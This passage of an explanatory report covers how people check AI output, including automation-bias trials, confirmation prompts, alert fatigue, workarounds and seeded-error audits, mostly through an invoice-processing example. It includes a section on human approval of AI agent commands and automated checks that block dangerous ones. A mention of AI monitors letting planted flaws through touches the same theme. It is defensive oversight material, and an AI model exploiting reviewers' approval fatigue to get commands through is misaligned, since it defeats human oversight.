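Doctors reasoned better when a cue rated each piece of AI advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 doctors with training in AI to work with or without the cue. Each doctor assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

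The cue showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was the same for every case, and a rating of the particular recommendation, displayed as a number and a traffic light. The rating was the average of the confidence scores that three AI models gave the recommendation.

According to the trial's ClinicalTrials.Veeva entry, written before the trial began, the light would be red if the average of the three models' ratings was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only if the average was 100%, and orange for anything in between. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 80% and the ratings were 90%, 65% and 70%, the average would be 75% and the light would be red.

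Reviewers scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which doctors had seen the cue. The score covered the diagnoses they considered, the findings for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Doctors with the cue scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). The true benefit could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. If the cue helped only in the three cases with wrong recommendations, the average gain in those cases would have been about 15 points.

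In the earlier trial of doctors in Pakistan, wrong recommendations lowered scores by 14 points, so a gain of 7.6 points would make up for about half of that loss. This comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments. The score is also not a detection rate, so a company can't use it to work out how many errors would remain.

The traffic light gave doctors information that the other group did not have. A red light meant that AI models, on average, had less confidence in the recommendation than ChatGPT's usual accuracy would justify. The trial tested a second check together with a way of displaying its result, and doctors might have done just as well with a plain written note that other models disagreed. The trial is not evidence that colouring an AI's output helps when the colours add no information.

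According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the three models were to be Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. One of the raters was therefore the model that produced the advice, and it might rate its own mistakes too leniently. Different models also often share errors. But the researchers inserted the trial's errors themselves, and these may have been easier to spot than ChatGPT's natural mistakes. A company that wants to copy the cue should first find out how often the light turns red for errors its own AI makes.

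Every doctor in the cue group saw both the accuracy figure and the traffic light, so the trial can't show whether one of them would have been enough. This matters because displaying a fixed accuracy figure takes almost no computing, while rating each recommendation for the traffic light means running three models every time. To separate the effects, the researchers would have needed one group that saw only the figure and another that saw only the traffic light.

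### Errors without a mark

A cue can make people less careful with everything it leaves unmarked. Suppose the clerk in the example catches 63% of the 200 wrong invoices without any cue and misses 74. If software marks 120 of the wrong invoices and the clerk catches 90% of those, the total missed then depends on how carefully the clerk reads the unmarked invoices.

| Share of unmarked errors the clerk catches | Uncaught marked errors | Uncaught unmarked errors | Total |
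|---|---|---|---|
| 63%, as before | 12 | 30 | 42 |
| 30% | 12 | 56 | 68 |
| 20% | 12 | 64 | 76 |

The cue prevents 32 errors a month if the clerk stays as attentive as before, but nearly all of that benefit disappears if the clerk catches only 30% of the unmarked errors. If the clerk catches less than 22.5% of them, the company would be better off without the cue.

There is good reason to expect some decline. In the prescribing software experiment described earlier, participants missed errors that triggered no alert. *Black Box Warning*, an article about AI in infectious disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' conclusion that automated cues appear to make people less likely to "seek out other diagnostic information".

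Marking also makes errors more common among the marked invoices and rarer among the rest. If the software wrongly marks 1% of the 9,800 correct invoices, it marks 218 invoices in all, and more than half of those contain errors. The other 9,782 contain 80 errors, or one in about 122, compared with one in 50 before marking. People miss more targets in visual searches when targets are rare. If the same is true of errors in invoices, even a clerk who doesn't trust the software will be more likely to miss the unmarked ones.

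The car experiment, however, gives a little evidence that coloured figures don't make people stop checking when the AI has high confidence. On a routine comparison where the AI's answer was correct, 5 of 24 people with coloured figures asked a meaningful follow-up question, compared with 2 of 19 without colours. But these numbers are tiny, and because the answer was correct, they don't show how many unmarked errors people would have caught.

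A mark that wrongly signals approval may be more dangerous than no mark. Suppose the software puts a green tick beside every invoice total that matches the sum of its lines. The clerk may take the tick as approval of the whole invoice and check the bank details less closely. If the clerk then catches 50% of wrong bank details instead of 77%, 13 more payments a month go to the wrong accounts, costing £26,000 at the £2,000 per error assumed earlier. The sum check would prevent only about six wrong amounts that the clerk would have missed.

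Omissions are especially hard to flag because the output contains nothing to mark. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that listed the terms a chatbot had looked up in a database about food and health. For the question "why is spinach good for gout?", the list included gout but not spinach, and users had to notice the missing row themselves. The researchers later built a better display and watched six people with experience in food science use it. Some recognised gaps from their own knowledge, but nobody could verify information that was missing from both the display and what they already knew.

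### Designing the display

These results support the earlier suggestion to show both values of a mismatch side by side. Most people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a link, so the interface should show the relevant line of the contract or invoice, with a link for anyone who needs the rest. Many participants also missed contradictions in a paragraph of text, and would probably have found them more easily in two adjacent columns. This layout removes the steps that people skipped, although none of these experiments tested it directly.

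The interface should mark few items. If the software in the example wrongly marked 5% of correct invoices instead of 1%, the clerk would have 610 marked invoices to check each month, up from 218, and only one in five would contain an error. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 102 hours rather than 36. The company could mark every mismatch in bank details but mark doubtful cost categories only on large invoices, where mistakes matter more.

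The interface should also state what the software did not check. *VizCopilot* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to a chatbot that searches a company's files. It showed each file as a circle on a map and highlighted the ones the chatbot had retrieved, so users could also see which files had been left out. In a study of 14 people, the map helped them notice and correct cases where the chatbot was using the wrong material, but it was less helpful for verifying the chatbot's answers.

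For an invoice, the display could look like this.

| Field | AI's entry | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account | Ends in 2218 | Supplier record: ends in 7034 | Mismatch |
| Total | €1,656.25 | Sum of lines, insurance and VAT: €1,656.25 | Match |
| Cost category | Office supplies | Nothing | Not checked |
| Deposit already paid | None | Nothing | Not checked |

"Not checked" should look different from "match" and apply to particular fields. A notice that the whole form may contain errors would be just another general warning, but the last row gives the clerk a reason to turn to the second page of the invoice, where the supplier has deducted the €500 deposit.

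## Confirmations that the software requires before work proceeds

A clerk can see a "mismatch" warning on the screen and approve the invoice anyway. To prevent this, the company can set the software to pause until the clerk takes a required step. Suppose the AI enters an account ending in 2218 and the supplier record has one ending in 7034. The software could display "Are you sure you want to pay this account?" and continue when the clerk clicks "Yes". It could show an empty field and require the clerk to type the number from the contract. Or it could compare the form with the supplier record and block the payment until they match.

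The "Yes" button isn't a verification step because it compares nothing, though a procedure manual might call it a confirmation like the others. Typing the number is a verification step only if the software compares what the clerk typed with the AI's entry. The block needs the clerk's attention only when there is a mismatch.

### Why people click through "are you sure?"

Developers of AI agents have good data on confirmation buttons because their products use so many. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval.

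Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that anyone was careless. To test for carelessness, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to use the agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

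| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company used both, the testers would add six commands to the 937 that the automated check had already stopped.

Anthropic sells the agent and was explaining why it had replaced the prompts. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the automated check blocked in the experiment. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers may be more careful with their own files. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest from the start. Even so, a detection rate of 13.6% for a clearly dangerous command is far below any of the rates for attentive reading.

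Many Claude Code users had stopped reading the approval prompts, and others had removed them, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". By June 2026 about half of command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

Hospitals have had the same problem for much longer. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact, the software shows an alert that the doctor can override. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a meta-analysis of 16 studies, found that doctors overrode 90% of these alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (2025), a larger review by O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, found a rate of 79.8%, with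 individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

Many of those overrides were correct. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, researchers reviewed 382 medication alerts against patients' records and judged only 28 (7.3%) to be clinically relevant. They had picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share among all alerts is probably higher. But a doctor who dismissed all 382 without reading them would have been wrong only 28 times, so dismissing alerts unread can easily become a habit. A doctor with that habit will dismiss the relevant alerts too. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues examined, the share of overrides that reviewers considered inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to more than 90%.

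*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analyzed three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians in and around New York. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any of them. At that rate, a clinician who sees five reminders per visit is about a third as likely to accept each one as a clinician who sees two (0.7³ = 0.34). Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The study also tested whether alerts lose their effect simply because users get used to them, and found that doctors and nurse practitioners did not accept six newly introduced reminders any less as the months passed.

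These findings are associations, and six reminders is a small sample. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which the response rate to one alert, about recruiting patients for a clinical trial, fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. But if the number of alerts matters more than their age, a company should get better results from removing needless prompts than from redesigning them every few months.

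Requiring a reason doesn't necessarily make people think. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 alerts. The most common reason, given for a third of the overrides, was "Will Monitor as Recommended". If the software accepts any reason from a list, people can choose one without thinking about the alert. An accounts department that asks for a reason before releasing a payment should therefore ask for something it can check, such as the name of the person at the supplier who confirmed the account and the time of the call.

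### Answering before seeing the advice

Typing an answer usually takes some thought, while clicking takes none. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several "cognitive forcing functions", which are ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. The study showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar. A simulated AI offered suggestions, but for a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

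Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion immediately with an explanation, and one of them also displayed the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. One forcing design made participants choose for themselves before seeing the suggestion, then let them revise their choice. Another made them wait 30 seconds, and a third hid the suggestion until they asked for it. The table shows the results for meals where the AI was wrong.

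| Design | Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but people with no AI still did much better on these meals.

Across all the meals, the forcing designs made almost no difference. Participants chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% without them. Since the forcing designs helped when the AI was wrong, they must have hurt slightly when it was right. The averages imply that participants chose correctly in those cases about 67% of the time with the forcing designs and 72% with the ordinary ones, though that difference could be chance. If it is real, the effects cancel out only because the AI was wrong so often. An AI that gets only 2% of invoices wrong would give people far more correct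 suggestions that they might reject by mistake.

This is a reason not to let the clerk's answer simply replace the AI's. If mismatches go to another person, as in blind re-entry, the clerk's mistakes cause some delay but don't end up in the payment. The form should also make rejecting a value as quick as approving it, because people reject fewer wrong figures when they have to enter the correction themselves.

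Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among their three forcing designs, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. A delay is easier to add to existing software, but forced delays have mostly failed in searches for rare targets, and errors in invoices are much rarer than the AI's errors were in this experiment. Requiring an answer at least lets the software compare the person's answer with the AI's.

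The forcing designs worked best, but participants rated them as more complex than the ordinary ones, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. On average, participants also liked and trusted them slightly less, though those differences weren't statistically significant. People who trusted a design more, or said they would like to use it often, tended to do worse on the meals where the AI was wrong. A company that chooses between two screens by asking clerks which they prefer may well choose the one that lets more errors through.

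The benefit also depended on the person. Buçinca and colleagues used four survey questions to measure need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised how often people with a high need for cognition chose both the right ingredient and its best replacement from 2% to 11%. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Choosing the right ingredient, regardless of the replacement, rose from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second. The forcing designs apparently helped both groups notice the AI's mistake, but the harder choice of a replacement improved mainly among people with a high need for cognition. Copying an account number from a contract is closer to the easier task of finding the ingredient.

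### Scanning bar codes before giving a drug

Hospitals can also have software check a drug against the doctor's order before a nurse gives it. The nurse scans the bar codes on the patient's wristband and on the drug, and the software alerts the nurse if the patient, drug, dose or time doesn't match.

*Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (Poon and colleagues, 2010) evaluated such a system as an American teaching hospital introduced it. Observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses, and the researchers reviewed 3,082 transcribed orders.

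| Type of error | Without scanning | With scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in giving drugs, apart from timing | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| Those that could have harmed the patient | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Errors in transcribing orders | 6.1% | 0% |

Errors other than timing errors fell by 41%, and the potentially harmful ones among them fell by 51%. Doses given too early or too late became 27% less common, but potentially harmful timing errors did not change significantly. By contrast, the compulsory double checks that Westbrook and colleagues observed in a children's hospital, nearly all of them primed, made no detectable difference.

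The transcription errors probably disappeared because the new system included an electronic record, so staff no longer had to copy orders by hand, and not because of the scanning. A company may be able to remove a similar step by asking its largest suppliers for structured electronic invoices, which leave the AI nothing to misread.

The hospital did not assign wards to scanning at random, so other changes may have contributed to the improvement. Later research supports the main result but suggests it depends heavily on the hospital. *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* (Mahmoud, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) summarises four systematic reviews, which suggest that scanning may reduce errors involving the wrong drug, dose, patient or route, with little effect on timing. The results vary considerably between studies. Most of the research comes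 from the US, where drugs usually arrive in single-dose packages with their own bar codes, whereas British wards often keep drugs in their original boxes. In the meta-analysis by Eze and colleagues, scanning and other technologies built into nurses' workflow, taken together, reduced errors more than the other kinds of intervention.

Some of the improvement that hospitals attribute to scanning may come from other technology. *Implementation of Medication-Related Technology and Its Impact on Pharmacy Workflow* reports that dispensing errors fell by 44%, from 6.3 to 3.5 per 100,000, between the period before a modernisation programme and the period after scanning began. But only one type of error fell significantly between the intermediate stage, before scanning, and the period after it began.

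### How staff work around a block

Scanning helps only when nurses scan the wristband on the patient and every package they are about to use. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006 and identified 15 ways in which staff avoided the procedure. Some printed extra copies of patients' wristbands and stuck them to carts, door frames or the scanner itself. Some wore several patients' bands on one sleeve. A nurse who needed several tablets for one dose might scan the same package repeatedly, although another package could contain a different strength. In each case the software recorded a match even though the nurse had not scanned the patient's own wristband or had not scanned every package.

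The nurses usually had practical reasons. Koppel and colleagues list 31 causes, including torn or smudged bar codes, failing batteries, and wristbands that patients had soaked or chewed. Some carts didn't fit through the door, so nurses scanned the drugs in the corridor and couldn't see alerts on the cart's screen from the bedside. Some nurses didn't want to wake a sleeping patient. In one example, the pharmacy sent two 20 mg tablets, but the system would accept only the bar code of a single 40 mg tablet, so the nurse had to override the software to give the correct dose.

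Overrides were also common. In a month of records from four of the hospitals, nurses gave 10.3% of drugs without a confirming scan of the drug. When staff can override a block this often, it works more like a warning.

These systems are now old, but workarounds have persisted. Eze and colleagues describe a study of four Dutch hospitals in which observers saw at least one workaround in 3,633 of 5,793 administrations (62.7%). The odds were 3.6 times as high on the late evening round as on the morning round. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals* analyses the same data and recommends software that fits the way nurses work. In a Norwegian hospital, nurses departed from the scanning policy in more than half of the observations, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021).

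An accounts department should expect clerks to find ways around these confirmations. A clerk who has to retype an account number can copy it from the AI's form and paste it into the blank field. If the software blocks a payment because the account differs from the supplier record, the quickest way to release it is to change the record. Both workarounds produce a match, and changing the record also makes every later comparison for that supplier unreliable. The software can prevent them by disabling paste, hiding the AI's entry and preventing clerks from editing the record. But if suppliers often change banks and approving a new account takes a week, clerks under pressure to pay on time will look for another way around the block. Speeding up approvals may therefore improve security more than adding restrictions.

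### Checking the payee's name before a transfer

Banks run a similar comparison for the payer. The payer enters a name and an account number, and the payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the two match. This is useful for invoices because the payee's bank checks the name against its own records, which gives the company a second source even when its own supplier record is wrong.

In the UK the service is called Confirmation of Payee and dates from 2019. It covers more than 99% of transfers through Faster Payments, the system for most everyday bank transfers, and banks run over 2 million checks a day, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*. The regulator says the service helps prevent fraud and misdirected payments, but doesn't say how many payments it has stopped or how many customers have paid despite a warning.

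Fraud losses are only an indirect guide to how well the check works. In authorised push payment fraud, a fraudster tricks someone into sending a transfer. The Payment Systems Regulator (2021) put losses at £355 million in the first half of 2021, and the Payment Systems Regulator's *Anti-fraud tool Confirmation of Payee expanded to hundreds of more firms* put them at over £213 million in the first half of 2024. Losses fell by about 40% while the check was spreading, but the totals can't show how much of that fall the check caused. They also exclude honest mistakes, which make up most of the errors in the invoice example.

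Since October 2024, a different policy has required British payment firms to reimburse most victims. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* attributes a more recent fall in fraud, of £73 million a year, to this rule. The regulator based this on an evaluation by Frontier Economics, which found that the rule gave firms a stronger incentive to prevent fraud.

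Banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar service, Verification of Payee, since 9 October 2025. The payee's bank reports a match, a close match, no match, or that verification was not possible (Banco de España, *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025*, 2025). For a close match, the payer also sees the name on the account.

Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, runs the payee-name check for banks in several countries and had processed 57.4 million requests by the end of February 2026. It says the service has prevented payments to accounts that don't match the payee's name, and it cites a population survey on the service's usefulness. A survey can show that people found the check helpful, but not how many payments would otherwise have gone to the wrong account.

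French figures give a rough idea of how often the check fails to confirm a name. Natixis' *Verification of Payee* reports that about 80% of 180 million transactions in the first month produced a match or a partial match, so the other 36 million or so must have produced no match or no result. Banks had feared that warnings would lead customers to abandon payments, but the number of transfers hardly changed. Some customers probably corrected the name and tried again, and many presumably went ahead anyway. Most of these results must have been false alarms or technical failures, because the banks would have noticed long ago if one transfer in five were going to the wrong person.

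Two weeks before the launch, the Euro Banking Association's *A match made in heaven* (2025) warned of practical problems that could affect the results and disrupt payments. According to the ECB (2025), members of a European payments forum later welcomed the launch as a success, though some reported less satisfactory experiences than others.

The name check compares two records, as a bar-code scanner does, but it ends in a warning that the payer can dismiss. In the invoice example, it would catch the error if the AI had copied the buyer's own IBAN, because that account is in the buyer's name. It would miss the error if the AI had copied the IBAN of an account the supplier no longer uses but hasn't closed. The check can also warn about a correct account if the supplier trades under one name and banks under another. A company can apply the check more strictly than its bank does by holding every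 payment to a new account when the result is "no match" until someone has called the supplier.

### How many alarms are genuine

When errors are rare, even an accurate check raises mostly false alarms. The share of alarms that are genuine is:

genuine share = (error rate × detection rate) ÷ [(error rate × detection rate) + (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate]

Wrong bank details appear on 50 invoices, or 0.5% of the total. If the software catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the invoices with correct details, 31% of its alarms are correct (0.0045 ÷ (0.0045 + 0.00995)) and about two in three are false. The table also shows what happens if the comparison comes after a clerk has corrected all but 12 of the errors. All the rates are assumptions.

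| False-alarm rate | Genuine share with 50 errors | Genuine share with 12 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 2% |
| 1% | 31% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 82% | 52% |

The software is equally accurate in both columns, but people who see its alarms after the clerk's review have much more reason to think it is usually wrong. It is therefore better to run the comparison first and show the clerk the result. Similarly, a better AI makes fewer mistakes, so a smaller share of the alarms will be genuine unless the false-alarm rate falls too.

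### When to block and when to warn

A low genuine share doesn't always rule out a block. Stopping the work is worth its cost when:

genuine share × loss per error > cost of settling one alarm

An alarm should count as genuine here only if nobody would otherwise catch the error. If settling an alarm takes ten minutes and costs £5, and a payment to the wrong account loses £2,000, a block is worthwhile even if only one alarm in 400 is genuine. For a wrong cost category, which costs £20 to correct later, at least one alarm in four has to be genuine. The second AI model considered earlier would find about 10 additional wrong categories among roughly 110 alarms, which is too few to justify stopping an invoice.

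For bank details, a warning would save time but lose more money than that time is worth. Suppose clerks acted on only 20% of genuine warnings, roughly the rate at which doctors accept drug-interaction alerts. Of the 45 wrong accounts the software found, they would stop nine and pay the other 36, losing £72,000. Requiring clerks to settle all 145 alarms would cost £725. Clerks might respond better than doctors, since a larger share of their alarms would be genuine, but a warning would be cheaper only if they stopped nearly every wrong payment.

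This arithmetic assumes that somebody resolves each alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the company would have to investigate more than 540 alarms a month to find 45 errors, and its staff might start releasing payments without calling anyone. At that rate, the company should reduce the false alarms before it relies on the block. One way is to store every confirmed change of account, so that a supplier that has changed banks triggers one alarm instead of one per invoice. Ancker and colleagues' finding about repeated reminders suggests that this would also make people more likely to act on the remaining alarms.

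Staff also need a legitimate way past a block, as the nurse with two 20 mg tablets did. When a payment is blocked because two records disagree, someone other than the clerk who prepared it should be able to release it, using evidence from outside those records. If the release takes only a few minutes, staff have less reason to invent a workaround.

*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of hospital software, describes systems that sort alerts by severity and others that require a justification only for serious alerts. So far, only single-hospital studies have shown that these systems are feasible, but the same approach could produce similar rules for invoices.

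| What the software finds | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The account differs from the supplier record | Block until a second employee has called the supplier | The loss is large and hard to reverse |
| The lines don't add up to the total | Block until a clerk has checked the page | The page usually settles it quickly |
| The bank returns a close match for a known supplier | Warn once and store the confirmed name | Most differences are harmless variations |
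| A second model chooses another cost category | Warn on large invoices only | Most errors are cheap to correct later |
| Nothing | Let the invoice proceed without asking "are you sure?" | The question adds no comparison |

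## Measuring the errors that still get through

The totals in the invoice example depend on assumed detection rates, and a company that wants actual rates has to measure them. Most companies already count the errors that people report, but that count is a poor estimate of how many got through.

An uncaught error is counted only if somebody notices and reports it. A supplier underpaid by €500 will probably complain, but one overpaid by €500 may not, and hardly anyone rereads last month's cost categories. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) found a similar problem in hospitals. Its *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) estimated that reporting systems captured 14% of the harm to patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme. Its *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) found that hospitals had missed half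 of such events, often because they defined harm narrowly.

Ten reported invoice errors would mean about 71 actual errors if staff and suppliers reported 14% of them, or 20 if they reported half. To find out which rate is closer to the truth, the company can plant errors, audit accepted work, compare what two checkers find, and study its logs.

### Planting known errors

A company that plants errors in a clerk's work knows how many there are to find. If it plants 100 and the clerk catches 63, the measured detection rate is 63%, and the true rate is probably between 53% and 72%. With only 20 planted errors, the range would be about twice as wide.

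Seeded errors should resemble the AI's own mistakes, so it makes sense to reuse real ones. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes two experiments on inspecting software requirements in which researchers put 15 to 29 real defects back into each document. Some of those defects had been found only in later stages of development. An accounts department should likewise include errors it learned about from complaints or audits. If it reuses only errors its checks caught, it will overestimate how good the checks are.

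Some of the planted errors should be omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, and without them the combined detection rate would have been a misleading 100%. On an invoice, the equivalent is deleting a line item or a deposit from the AI's form.

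*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a design that measures false alarms, which Litvak didn't do. It uses four copies of each scientific paper, one of which has no planted errors. Anything a reviewer flags where nobody planted an error may be a false alarm. Each of the other three copies contains four planted errors, which keeps errors reasonably rare. Together, these three cover four types of error at three levels of difficulty.

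The company also has to decide what counts as a catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They said they disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with planted errors, compared with 17% when the AI was right. People can evidently notice an error without correcting it. For an invoice, a catch should mean that the clerk stopped or corrected the error.

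The clerk should also have stopped the invoice for the right reason. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026) reports a test in which researchers compared each reviewer's stated concerns with the changes in the forged files. Similarly, a clerk who rejects an invoice because of its date hasn't caught the wrong account number planted in it.

Seeded errors can also test AI checkers. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) describes a model that checked data people had extracted from research documents. After the researchers introduced errors, the model accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also did not flag two swapped columns, and cited page numbers to support the misplaced entries. Current models would probably do better, but a company can run the same test on whichever model it uses.

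*Human review*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option for testing human reviewers. Few organisations seem to publish results from such tests. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers report how many deliberately planted flaws get past both their AI monitors and their human reviewers, and notes that no comparable test of those reviewers is public.

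### Keeping track of the seeds

In January 2010 Slovak border police hid two batches of explosives in an airline passenger's luggage to test their sniffer dogs. A dog found them, but the handler removed only one batch before he was called away to another job, and he forgot to come back. The passenger flew to Dublin with the second batch. *Slovakian comedy of errors*, in The Irish Times, reports that the Slovak authorities sent a warning that reached the baggage handlers instead of the airport, and that Irish police raided the man's flat three days later.

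A planted invoice that nobody removes is less dangerous, but it can still send real money to the wrong account. The company should plant errors only in copies of old invoices, give each copy a hidden identifier, and have the payment system block every identifier on the list, even if a clerk approves the invoice. It should test this block before planting the first invoice. At the end of each day, software can compare the lists of planted and removed invoices to find any left behind. The software also has to keep planted invoices out of the ledger and the supplier record, where a false account number could corrupt later comparisons.

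Clerks should know that the company plants errors, but not when or where. If every planted error comes from a supplier that closed last year, the clerks will soon recognise them and the measured detection rate will be too high.

### Do planted errors make people more careful?

Airports have long tested screeners during real work. Their Threat Image Projection software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and afterwards tells the screener it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results are too low have to retrain. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) cite research that found higher detection rates at airports with the system than at those without it. They tested whether planted targets could themselves improve detection.

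In their fourth experiment, 81 students searched screens of letters and shapes for either of two rare targets. In one block of trials, the researchers added 50 probe trials, which always contained a target, to the 150 ordinary ones. The students found 74.4% of the ordinary targets in that block, compared with 68.7% in a block without probes, and false alarms stayed below 2%. The benefit did not depend reliably on whether students received feedback after each probe.

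But the probes mostly helped people find whatever the probes contained. The target that appeared in 80% of them became easier to find (from 70.5% to 78.9%), while the improvement for the other target was too small to rule out chance. In an earlier experiment, the probes didn't help people find a target that never appeared in them. If the same holds for invoices, planting only wrong amounts won't make clerks better at finding wrong bank details.

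Chen and Howe got a less encouraging result in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016). They compared planted targets, or catch trials, with double screening, in which two people examine each image separately and a third settles disagreements. With catch trials, only one person initially examined each image and spent the time saved on extra images that always contained a target. This raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%.

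When the targets were fuzzy ovals that looked like tumours, people with catch trials found more of them than people in the double-screening version. But false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and they were no better at telling targets from harmless shapes. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial. Their participants were mostly students without medical training, and only 13 of them did the initial screening under both methods.

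The two studies' results may differ because a letter is either a T or not, while a fuzzy oval can easily pass for background noise. An account number is more like the letter, but a cost category is often more like the oval, so frequent seeded errors might lead clerks to question correct categories.

Seeding at the rate Becker and colleagues used, one seed for every three ordinary invoices, would also add about 3,300 invoices a month, or 56 hours of reading at a minute each. The company needs far fewer to measure detection, and it should keep them rare because frequent seeds could make clerks more alert than usual. Twenty a month would raise the error rate from 2% to only about 2.2% and provide 100 seeds in five months.

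### Auditing accepted work

Seeds measure how well a check works, but they can't show how many real errors remain. To estimate that, the company can draw a random sample of accepted invoices and check every field against the original document, the contract and the purchase order. If it finds no errors in n invoices, the highest error rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

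Finding no errors in a sample of 300 invoices is still consistent with an error rate of about 1%, or 100 invoices in 10,000. If 74 errors remained among the month's invoices, a sample of 300 would contain none of them about one time in nine. If 39 remained, this would happen about three times in ten. One clean sample can't show whether a new check has cut the errors from 74 to 39, but a year of monthly samples probably could.

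Checking similar invoices provides less evidence than checking the same number of unrelated ones. An audit in *VeRA* (2026), a paper on generating maths problems, found no errors in 209 variants, which puts an upper limit of 1.4% on the error rate. But variants from the same family used the same program to calculate the answer, so they could share its errors. Counting each of the 149 families once raises the limit to 2.0%. If the 300 invoices came from 120 suppliers, each with its own template, counting each supplier once would raise the limit from 1% to about 2.5%.

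The auditor can miss errors too. If the auditor only reads the invoices and catches 63% of errors, the true error rate could still be about 1.6% even when the auditor finds no errors in a sample of 300. The audit therefore needs the most reliable comparisons available, even if they are too slow for everyday use.

How the company draws the sample can matter more than how large the sample is. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports an audit of an AI that scored other models' answers. For one type of prompt, 67% of its positive verdicts were right in a sample of difficult cases, compared with 96% in a representative sample. An accounts department will similarly overestimate its error rate if it audits only suspicious invoices, and underestimate it if it leaves out the awkward suppliers.

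An overall rate can also hide a weak category. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), an AI that extracted social information from clinical notes agreed with people 88% of the time, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The paper proposes using the results so far to choose each new item to check, with a statistical test that remains valid under this selection and early stopping. In the experiment, the method learned to concentrate on the weak categories. A company that uses the simple formula must fix the sample size in advance and not stop early because the results look good.

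Random samples are a poor way to find rare, expensive errors. If 12 of 10,000 invoices still have wrong bank details after checking, a random sample of 300 has about a 70% chance of containing none of them. Reviewers would learn more about the check by planting wrong bank details beforehand and counting how many it catches.

### Estimating the total from two checkers

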